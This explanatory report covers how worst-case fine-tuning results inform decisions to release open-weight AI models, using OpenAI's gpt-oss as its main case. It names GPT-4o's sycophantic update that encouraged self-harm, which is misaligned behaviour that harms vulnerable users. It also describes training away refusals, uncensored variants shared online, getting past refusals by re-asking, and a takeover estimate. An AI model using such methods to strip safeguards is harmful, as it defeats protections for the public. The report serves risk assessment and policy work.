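# How worst-case fine-tuning results feed into decisions to release open-weight AI models

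## What is decided when a model's weights are released, and why test it by fine-tuning first?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models are examples. Many other leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or control what people do with them. Some developers therefore train the model further before release, as a malicious user might, and measure how dangerous it becomes. This is called worst-case fine-tuning, and a developer can weigh the results when deciding whether to publish.

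### Weights, refusals and guardrails

A language model is a computer program whose output depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, had about 1.5 billion of them. During training, the program processes an enormous body of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. Producing the weights is the expensive part, and Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

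Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to some purpose, such as drafting legal documents or working in a language the original developer neglected. Developers also use it to train the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help making a pathogen more dangerous. Because these refusals come from training, they are part of the weights and every copy includes them, but more training can also remove them.

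Guardrails are the filters and monitoring that a provider runs around a hosted model, separate from its weights. Software may screen each request and check each answer before the user sees it, and staff may review the logs for signs of abuse and close accounts. Providers of closed models rely heavily on these measures because they don't depend on the model itself being safe.

### What a download leaves behind

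The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that guardrails work only while someone controls access to the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

| Protection | On a hosted model | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider applies them to every user | A user can leave them out |
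| Monitoring | The provider can see how people use the model | Nobody oversees private copies |
| Account bans | The provider can shut out an abuser | There is no account to close |
| Fixes | The provider updates the model for everyone | Each user chooses whether to update |
| Recall | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies keep running |
| Refusals | Present in the weights | Present until someone trains them away |

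A developer can still publish a filter alongside the weights, which helps honest companies that build products on the model, but an attacker can run the model without the filter.

Refusals last only a little longer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make safety training hard to undo. When outside teams attacked the best of these methods, the protection failed after several hundred steps of fine-tuning at most. Even if a model withstands thousands of steps, breaking it may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. Not every attacker needs the skill to do this, because one competent person can remove the refusals and upload the result for everyone else. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel counted thousands of such "uncensored" variants on Hugging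 Face, the main site for sharing models.

Two OpenAI releases show that a developer can roll back a closed model but can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it published that August, for which Casper and colleagues noted more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can remove a model, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere.

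### Why developers publish weights anyway

Most of what people value in open weights also comes from this loss of control. Research is the clearest case. Scientists who study how a model works internally need the weights, since a chat window shows them only the answers. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a release policy statement by the American AI company Thinking Machines, the field knows how shallow refusals are only because researchers could take open models apart. Auditors, regulators and academics can also check a developer's claims without asking its permission.

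Open weights also give organisations local control. A hospital or ministry can run the model on its own machines, so sensitive data stays in-house and no provider can alter or retire the copy it uses. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open-weight models also help with defence, because security teams can adapt them to look for software flaws and respond to attacks without depending on a handful of closed providers. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

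Open weights also increase competition, because smaller firms can build on a model they couldn't afford to train. This competition lowers prices for attackers as well as other users. At list prices, one long run of a simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 on Anthropic's closed Opus models and an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

For a model too weak to do serious harm, these benefits may well be enough to justify release. Fewer new models are clearly that weak. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had announced that it would release the weights within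 days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected systems, but the capability is still worth measuring carefully before anyone can download the model.

### Three things a tester can measure

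Before release, a tester can examine the model as shipped, with its refusals removed, or after further training in a dangerous field. These tests measure different things, and their scores can differ greatly.

Testing the model as shipped means giving dangerous tasks to the version the developer intends to publish. This is the right test for what ordinary users will encounter, including unintended harm. It has a serious flaw as a measure of what an attacker could do, because a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it declined to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, reports an example. The model scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused them, but after further training it beat the human experts' score on the same set. The zero alone would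 have given a decision-maker almost no information about the risk of publishing the weights.

Removing a model's refusals helps show whether a low score reflects refusal or inability. The tester trains the model to stop declining harmful requests, without teaching it new skills, and then repeats the dangerous tasks, so the score reflects abilities that the weights already contain. Because removing refusals costs little and others soon share the result, this is roughly the model the public will have shortly after release, whatever the developer intended. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the gap between the intact and modified versions of two model families, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The gap widened as the models grew, so testing only the intact version is most misleading for models with the greatest underlying ability. Fine-tuning sometimes made the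 answers worse, while directly editing the model's internals did not, so a poor removal method can make a model look safer than it is.

For some models, the first two tests give similar results. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted version of Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

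In worst-case fine-tuning, the tester trains the model in a dangerous field, typically biology or hacking, to find the most dangerous capability an attacker could draw from it. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning. The result depends on which attacker the tester assumes. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically expert group that can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Few criminals fit that description, but Tse and colleagues hold that a developer should still judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it, because the developer cannot control who uses published weights. They add that such a group can pass its improved version on to people with no skill.

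A high score shows that the ability is within reach, though test questions are only a proxy for real harm, and a novice might never manage the training that produced the score. A low score deserves less trust because it shows only that one team failed to find the ability with the methods it tried. In practice, "worst case" means the worst case that the tester found. Casper and colleagues list many other ways to modify a model, such as merging it with another model, and testers have studied most of them much less than fine-tuning. A model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge may still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies the right textbook.

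Expert bodies broadly agree that developers should do this kind of testing. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) calls testing after adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists worst-case misuse testing, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities. But as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since published a fine-tuning study of its Inkling models. The variants it describes were optimised to comply with harmful requests, so the study is closer to refusal removal than to training in a dangerous field.

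### The decisions open to a developer

Whatever the tests show, the developer has more choices than yes or no:

- Release: publish the weights, usually with documentation of how the model performed in tests.
- Delay: postpone the launch, for more testing or to give defenders time to prepare.
- Alter the model: reduce the dangerous ability and test again. The most durable known method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, but that happens before the model exists, so a bad result just before launch may mean training a new one.
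- Stage access: widen it in steps, for example from vetted testers to a hosted service to downloadable weights.
- Host only: offer the model as a service, with guardrails, and keep the weights private.
- Withhold: give nobody outside the company access.

A developer that hosts or withholds a model can still publish the weights a year later, when defences have improved or the model no longer stands out, but it cannot take back weights it has released. This is a strong argument for caution when the tests are unclear. However, waiting denies researchers and users the benefits in the meantime, and a competitor may publish something similar. Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning, a middle option in which customers adapt a model that stays on the provider's servers, keeps most of the benefits of openness. But the company sells such a service, and users who need the model on their own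 machines would probably disagree.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing four successively larger versions over nine months in 2019. Its *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals were meant to give time to study risks and benefits. Outside researchers fine-tuned the model to produce extremist propaganda, and OpenAI had said that this kind of finding might change its plans. OpenAI still released the largest version that November, reporting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

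Tse and colleagues propose a more formal link between test and decision, using three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, but only if the risk is acceptable for both the original model and maliciously modified versions. Yellow means restricted or staged access, and red means suspending the release. The framework is voluntary, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Petropoulos and colleagues had similarly complained after the gpt-oss release that the choice rested on each developer's own judgement and that outsiders could only take the company's word for it.

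## How does a fine-tuning result become a yes or a no?

Worst-case fine-tuning produces a score, such as the percentage of expert-level biology questions that the retrained model answers correctly. The developer then has to decide whether that score is low enough to publish the weights. It can compare the score with a fixed limit, with models that people can already download, or with a model that reviewers have placed below the limit. The same score can pass one comparison and fail another, so a developer that chooses the comparison after seeing the score can often find one that permits release.

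### Absolute, relative and reference rules

Under an absolute rule, the developer sets a capability threshold in advance and publishes the weights only if the model stays clearly below it:

worst-case score + uncertainty < capability threshold − safety margin

The uncertainty term covers measurement error. A model's score changes from one run of a test to the next, and Wallace and colleagues report that the error ranges on some of their tests were several percentage points wide. The safety margin covers what the test did not measure, such as a better fine-tuning method that somebody invents later. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of buildings, which engineers design to bear several times the expected load.

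Developers need a larger margin for open weights than for a hosted model, because they can't tighten guardrails or withdraw the model after release. Tse and colleagues argue that an ability that is tolerable in a hosted model may cross the threshold in a downloadable one. They would also let the threshold depend on how well society can cope. For example, if DNA suppliers screened every order for dangerous sequences, a model that was too risky to publish last year might become acceptable. They leave the size of the margin to the developer's overall judgement.

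The relative rule rests on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one may protect very few people. The developer therefore limits the increase:

worst-case score − score of the best downloadable reference model ≤ permitted increase

Added risk is often easier to estimate than total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are too rare to give researchers much evidence about absolute probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage increase, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

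The relative rule also depends on assumptions about attackers. Williams and colleagues examined companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, attackers must already know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Publishing weights raises the same problem, because a new model from a famous company, with good documentation and modest hardware needs, could reach people who would never have found or managed to run the older one, even if both get the same score.

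A reference rule avoids having to locate the threshold on the test's scale. The developer finds a model that reviewers have already judged to be below the threshold, and reasons as follows:

if worst-case score < score of the cleared model, then the candidate is below the threshold too

Such comparisons are common. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed o3 model, and the EU Code of Practice provides for "safe reference models". Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek now sorts its models into tiers by comparing them with existing ones, and requires a documented safety margin before it publishes the most capable ones.

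The inference depends on the original judgement being sound. It also assumes that the tests cover the abilities an attacker needs, since a model could do worse on every test and still be better at something nobody tested. Testers must have drawn out the candidate's abilities at least as thoroughly as the cleared model's, or the candidate will look weaker than it is. The reviewers must also have cleared the other model for its lack of ability. If they cleared it partly because its provider filters requests and closes abusers' accounts, their decision has little bearing on a model anyone can download.

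The gap between the two scores also has to be larger than the measurement error, and it can be tiny. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put their fine-tuned version one point ahead of o3 on the same kind of test. Neither difference would be a strong basis for a decision by itself.

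### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses a 100-point test of dangerous biology skills and sets the threshold at 70, with a safety margin of 10. Scores are accurate to within 4 points. The developer permits an increase of 3 points over the best downloadable model, and reviewers have cleared a hosted model that scored 61.

Model A scores 58 after worst-case fine-tuning, at a time when the best downloadable model scores 56. Model B scores 40, but it appears earlier, when the best downloadable model scores 30.

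| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: score plus 4 must be below 60 | 58 + 4 = 62, fail | 40 + 4 = 44, pass |
| Relative: no more than 3 points above the best downloadable model | 58 − 56 = 2, pass | 40 − 30 = 10, fail |
| Reference: below the cleared model's 61 | 58 < 61, pass | 40 < 61, pass |

Model B is a big advance on other open models but is still far from dangerous. Blocking its release would deprive users of a good deal and prevent little serious harm, although such a large jump might be a reason to test it again. Model A is more worrying. It adds almost nothing to what people can already download, but it is too close to the threshold to release if the developer takes its own safety margin seriously.

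The reference rule passes Model A because reviewers accepted the hosted model, which scored 61. That score was below the threshold of 70 but within the 10-point margin that the developer wants for open weights. The reviewers could accept it because the provider had guardrails. If the developer applies their verdict to downloadable weights, it drops the safety margin without deciding to.

Measurement error makes Model A's two passes even less convincing. When two scores each have an error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has an error of about √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points. Model A may therefore be no weaker than the cleared model, and its lead over the best downloadable model could be as large as 7.7 points instead of 2. A developer that added this uncertainty to the relative rule would reject the model, even though the written rule would look almost the same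 to an outsider.

### From a threat to a test score

Unlike the test score in the example, actual thresholds are usually descriptions of a threat. In OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. Nobody can responsibly test this directly by having novices try to make a pathogen with and without the model, so testers use substitutes.

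One of OpenAI's substitutes shows how large the gap is. Scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. They then introduced a mistake into a step, described what would go wrong, and asked for the cause. Twelve experts answered 52 such questions, and OpenAI took the 80th percentile of their scores as its warning level. A model that beats this level is good at diagnosing failed experiments. But to build a working weapon with the model's help, a beginner would also have to know what to ask, carry out the advice by hand, and obtain the materials, and the test measures none of these.

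*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that established safety standards define risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A benchmark score measures neither, so someone has to judge how much an extra ten points would change an attacker's chance of success. The relationship need not be smooth, so ten points might make no difference or might remove the one obstacle that had stopped most people.

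Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Wallace and colleagues say that a poor result on their hacking tests is strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, while a good result does not prove that it has reached the threshold. Once a model passes most of the available tests, the developer can no longer use the scores to rule out danger and has to rely much more on judgement.

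Researchers have tried to narrow the gap. Human-uplift studies measure what people can do with a model's help, by having some participants attempt a safer substitute for a dangerous task with an AI model and others with only internet search. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more formal approach, in which analysts break an attack into steps and estimate each step's probability without AI, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert opinion. They then estimate how access to a language model changes the risk. This gives other people specific numbers to dispute instead of a vague judgement, but many of those numbers still come from expert opinion.

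Outsiders usually can't check how a developer made this judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' policies on whether they define acceptable risk in terms others could verify, and every company scored below 25%.

### What a low score proves

Even a perfect threshold would leave a problem with the score itself, because the reported worst case is only the worst that the testers found:

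true worst case = best result found + whatever the testers missed

Running the same test a hundred times reduces the random error but not the last term. If a developer reports 58 plus or minus 4, the margin covers only the error in measuring its own attempt, and another team might still reach 68.

Tse and colleagues say that ordinary testing can give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, whereas tampering with its weights gives "tighter upper bounds". They cite Che and colleagues, whose experiments support a narrower claim.

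Che and colleagues started with a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology. Adding one published model gave them 65 versions. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activity. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also did at least as well in 60 versions as a separate attack that AISI had kept secret from most of the team.

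This is good evidence that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what an attacker could achieve by prompting, though not a strict upper limit. On the original Llama model, before anyone had suppressed its knowledge, the best prompt attack reached 75% on the biology test, while the best tampering attack reached 71%. More importantly, an attacker who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model, and the experiment doesn't set an upper limit on what a longer or cleverer round of fine-tuning could do. The experiment also tested models from only one family.

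Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks on a version protected by TAR, one of the suppression methods, raised the biology score by more than ten points. A team that had tried only the other eight would have reported much stronger protection than the model had. TAR was not a practical defence in any case, because it had damaged the model's general usefulness.

Training time also matters, because a result after a fixed amount of training may not last if training continues. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences against malicious fine-tuning to four open-weight models, then kept training the models on harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the final model was more harmful than the released one, though one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. Some attacks also damaged the model's general ability. The experiments measured willingness to help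 with harmful requests, not how far training can add new scientific skill.

Zloczower and colleagues recall a check from earlier security research, which is to plot the attacker's success against the number of attack steps and make sure that doubling the steps doesn't increase it. A curve that has levelled off is much better evidence than a single score, but it still covers only one method. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their own fine-tuning might have fallen short, including limited training data and simple tools. They also didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

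The number of attempts can also change the answer. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live network, but a well-funded group searching for flaws in publicly available code could let the model keep trying. Before comparing a score with a threshold, the developer therefore has to decide how many attempts its imagined attacker gets.

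A low score is still useful evidence. If several independent teams use different methods and large budgets and all get results well below the threshold, the model is less likely to have a dangerous hidden ability. The safety margin should be larger when only one team has tried.

### Small steps and a crossed threshold

The relative rule has another weakness, which appears only over a series of releases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best downloadable model scores 45, the danger threshold is 70, and every developer may exceed the current best by 3 points. The next model scores 48 and becomes the new reference, so the one after it can score 51. The eighth release reaches 69 and the ninth reaches 72. Every developer has followed the rule, but anyone can now download a model above the threshold. If a new leader appears every two months, this takes a year and a half.

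In general, the number of releases needed to reach the threshold is:

(capability threshold − starting score) ÷ permitted increase

If the permitted increase is halved, the same total increase can still be reached in roughly twice as many releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can compound, and Wallace and colleagues raise this concern about open-weight releases in particular. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects basing an open-weight release on a comparison with the previous one, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

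The permitted score can also rise in one jump. If a careless developer publishes a model that scores 75, the relative rule allows everyone else to publish at 78. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

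When a model scoring 69 is already online, publishing one that scores 72 may add very little danger. A company that refuses to publish gives up the benefits of release, while attackers use the older model anyway. Risk still accumulates over successive releases, though no single decision causes most of it.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* and the discussion around it show why this reply is hard to answer from inside one company. One side argued that with only three to ten leading developers, each developer's marginal risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. The other side answered that this doesn't follow, and started with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance would be 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and removing one developer would reduce it only to 96%. Each company could truthfully say that stopping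 would lower the risk by about three percentage points, even though catastrophe was almost certain.

Still, the reply leaves out part of a release's effect. Publishing a model makes its abilities available and also raises the reference score for later releases. If competitors use a relative rule, releasing a model that scores 72 may let another developer release one that scores 75. A developer that ignores this effect underestimates its marginal risk.

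The most direct fix is to keep the reference point fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available, with a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023. With a fixed baseline, each comparison includes all the small increases since that baseline. In the example, the developer could keep 45 as its reference score and permit a total increase of 15. This is equivalent to an absolute limit of 60, so it has the same drawback as any absolute rule. Once a rival has published a model that scores 65, a company that withholds one scoring 61 gives up benefits and may prevent little harm.

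A developer could instead require a model to pass both the absolute and the relative rule. The relative rule would then be only an extra precaution, which could catch a sudden jump like Model B's. If passing either rule is enough, a developer can release a model that fails the absolute rule because of what a competitor has already released. Wallace and colleagues say that open-weight developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, and the accumulation argument is a strong reason to require both rules.

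Tse and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of whether the combined growth in capability has changed the appropriate threshold. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, proposes a review after events such as the publication of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, or evidence that people have removed guardrails, without waiting for the next generation of models. A review can change the rule for the next release but can't recall earlier ones, so it must happen while the best downloadable model is still well short of the threshold. One company's review also doesn't restrain its competitors.

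### Weighing harm against benefit directly

All of these rules treat danger as a limit, and none of them counts what people gain from the model. A developer could instead estimate both and publish the weights only if:

expected benefit > expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all bad outcomes. The baseline is what would happen if the developer kept the weights private, so benefits that a hosted version would also provide do not count.

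In 2025, an AI safety researcher weighed the harms and benefits of open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The researcher guessed that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, and would cause perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year overall. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so an increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 requires a larger increase or deadlier pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths amount to $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year. The researcher doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights would be that large.

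The same researcher puts the chance of AI systems escaping human control and taking over at about 30%, and expects AI to kill roughly a fifth of humanity on average across possible futures. Open weights might reduce this danger slightly, by helping independent safety researchers and by showing the public what AI can do. A slight reduction would be enough, because a fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, and saving 100,000 lives would require lowering that expected toll by only about one part in 16,000. The researcher concludes that the benefits of release probably outweigh the harms, even for a model that could help amateurs make weapons.

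The researcher would not campaign for such releases, because they would lead to many deaths and their benefit was uncertain. But the researcher also thought that people who worry most about losing control of AI should not campaign against them. The researcher expected the harms of open weights to outweigh the benefits once models could greatly speed up AI research, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. The case for open weights would also weaken if outside safety researchers had better access to closed models, since they would then have less need of downloadable weights.

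The argument is fragile because it depends on such a small fraction. If open weights increased the danger of losing control by one part in 16,000, perhaps by helping more people build powerful systems, this effect would count against release instead of for it, and the expected harm would double. Nobody can measure an effect that small. A reader who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely, or that governments will handle it well, will reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of deaths.

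A fine-tuning score doesn't settle the calculation either. It may help someone estimate how much a model would assist an attacker, but the number of people who would try, and their chance of success, have to be estimated from other evidence. The benefits of release have to be estimated too. If the comparison assumes that similar weights are already available, each new release will again appear to do little harm, even if the harm adds up across releases.

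*Who Does Withholding Delay?* refines the calculation by considering who gains from a release. Releasing a model may narrow the gap between well-funded groups and everyone else while increasing the total dangerous ability in the world. The paper's checklist for a release committee includes malicious fine-tuning results, the alternatives each kind of actor already has, the users a release would newly enable, and unlikely but extreme outcomes. It also proposes that when a developer gives defenders early access, the timetable should depend on concrete progress, such as tested software patches.

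A company that judges whether the benefits of releasing its own model outweigh the risks also receives much of the commercial benefit, while the people who might die in a pandemic have no say. The researcher who defended the benefits of open weights recognised this, and described releasing a model that might be above the danger threshold as an aggressive act unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. Thresholds are cruder than comparing benefits and risks, but a company can commit to one before it knows how its model will score, which makes it harder to adjust the estimated benefits until they justify a launch.

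## How did OpenAI and Thinking Machines justify releasing their models?

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, after postponing the launch in July. Before the release, it put the larger model through worst-case fine-tuning. It published most of the scores, so outsiders can follow much of its reasoning. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026, arguing similarly that the models added little to what people could already download. It described its tests but published almost none of the results relevant to that argument.

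### The questions OpenAI asked

In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the document that accompanied the release, the company starts with the model as shipped. In that form, gpt-oss-120b stayed below the "High" level in all three fields that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI then asked two more questions:

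- Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
- Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology?

The question about High is an absolute test, while the question about other open models is a relative one. OpenAI reported reassuring answers to both, but did not say whether it would have gone ahead with the release if only one answer had been reassuring.

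Wallace and colleagues, who ran the experiments at OpenAI, did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement because it was far from the High threshold in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology, where gpt-oss was strongest. In hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared it only with o3, so the published results do not show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open models of the time.

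### Could an attacker reach "High" in biology?

Wallace and colleagues trained their worst-case model in stages. They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it to search the web while it worked and gave it extra training in biology. Some of the biology material was laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes, because in early experiments the model had trailed human experts most at finding such mistakes.

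The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues charted for their four main biology tests, next to the expert scores that OpenAI and the paper report. The o3 column is for a version with web search and no refusals. The rival open models had neither web search nor extra training.

| Test | gpt-oss before tuning | Refusals removed | Plus web search and biology training | o3 | Best open rival | Experts |
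|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical ("tacit") biology knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 63 or 80 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA: fixing published lab procedures | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench: fixing unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 36.4 |

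On long-answer questions about biological threats, the fine-tuned model scored more than three times as high as the experts. On practical knowledge, it beat the 63% scored by a scientist at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% that the experts' most common answers would score. It fell well short of the experts on both tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The claim that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold in biology therefore depends mostly on its weakness at troubleshooting.

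Training raised the ProtocolQA score by less than two points over the untuned model, even though Wallace and colleagues had aimed some of their data at that weakness. If the training was good, this suggests a limit that an attacker would also struggle to overcome. Wallace and colleagues accept that their training material may instead have been too limited.

OpenAI also used o3 as a reference model because it had already judged o3 to be below High. It based that judgement on o3's ability and did not rely on guardrails, so the judgement can carry over to downloadable weights. o3 was clearly ahead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss on the two tests of fixing procedures and level with it on the other two. The one-point lead for gpt-oss on practical knowledge, mentioned earlier, comes from the paper's text, but the charted scores put it about one point behind.

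Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average in four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. According to the charted scores, it did better than o3 on knowledge of dangerous pathogens (53.6% against 49.0%) and slightly better on molecular biology methods, but worse on questions that only a few specialists could answer (47.9% against 54.8%). SecureBio also tested the model by hand and found it less reliable than o3, with shallower answers. The paper's summary that fine-tuned gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 is fair for OpenAI's own tests but oversimplifies SecureBio's results.

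If gpt-oss is roughly level with o3 on many tests, the case for releasing it depends heavily on whether OpenAI was right to rate o3 below High capability. OpenAI had little room for error, since it had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology only weeks before it released gpt-oss.

### The hacking results

The cybersecurity case was easier because OpenAI considered even its best released models well below High. Wallace and colleagues trained a separate version of gpt-oss on 264 practice challenges, in which the model must break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden string of text. On unseen professional-level challenges, it scored three percentage points below o3 and within measurement error of the untuned model.

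They also tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model scored zero without help. OpenAI says in the model card that hints made no difference, but the paper implies that they did.

According to Wallace and colleagues, the training achieved little partly because the original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Web search hardly helped either, because the model didn't try it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, which more training on hacking challenges would not obviously fix. The low hacking score could go out of date quickly, since a better general-purpose way of running the model might fix several of these failures at once.

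### Would the release advance open models?

To judge how much gpt-oss would add to what existing open-weight models could already do, OpenAI compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On practical knowledge and on long answers about threats, at least one of these models did about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

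OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune every rival, so it compared gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning with models that had not been fine-tuned to the same extent. This difference makes the comparison more cautious. If a rival matches the worst case for gpt-oss even without that fine-tuning, the release probably adds little on that test.

However, on TroubleshootingBench, which tests the ability to fix laboratory procedures, both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss beat all three rival open models by a statistically significant margin. Weakness in this skill kept gpt-oss below the High threshold. OpenAI therefore gave the skill great weight when judging whether gpt-oss was dangerous, but much less when judging whether it went beyond existing open models, a question it decided by the results on most of the tests. A stricter reader could say that gpt-oss did advance open models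 in the skill that mattered most, though the advance may not have helped anyone much in practice because gpt-oss was still well below the experts.

The answer also changed during testing as competitors released new models. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of that model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI added them to its comparison and concluded that they had caught up with gpt-oss. SecureBio never tested those two, so the deciding finding rests only on OpenAI's own comparison. Under a rule that judges a model relative to existing ones, a model that looks like too large a step can become acceptable a little later because competitors have released comparable models.

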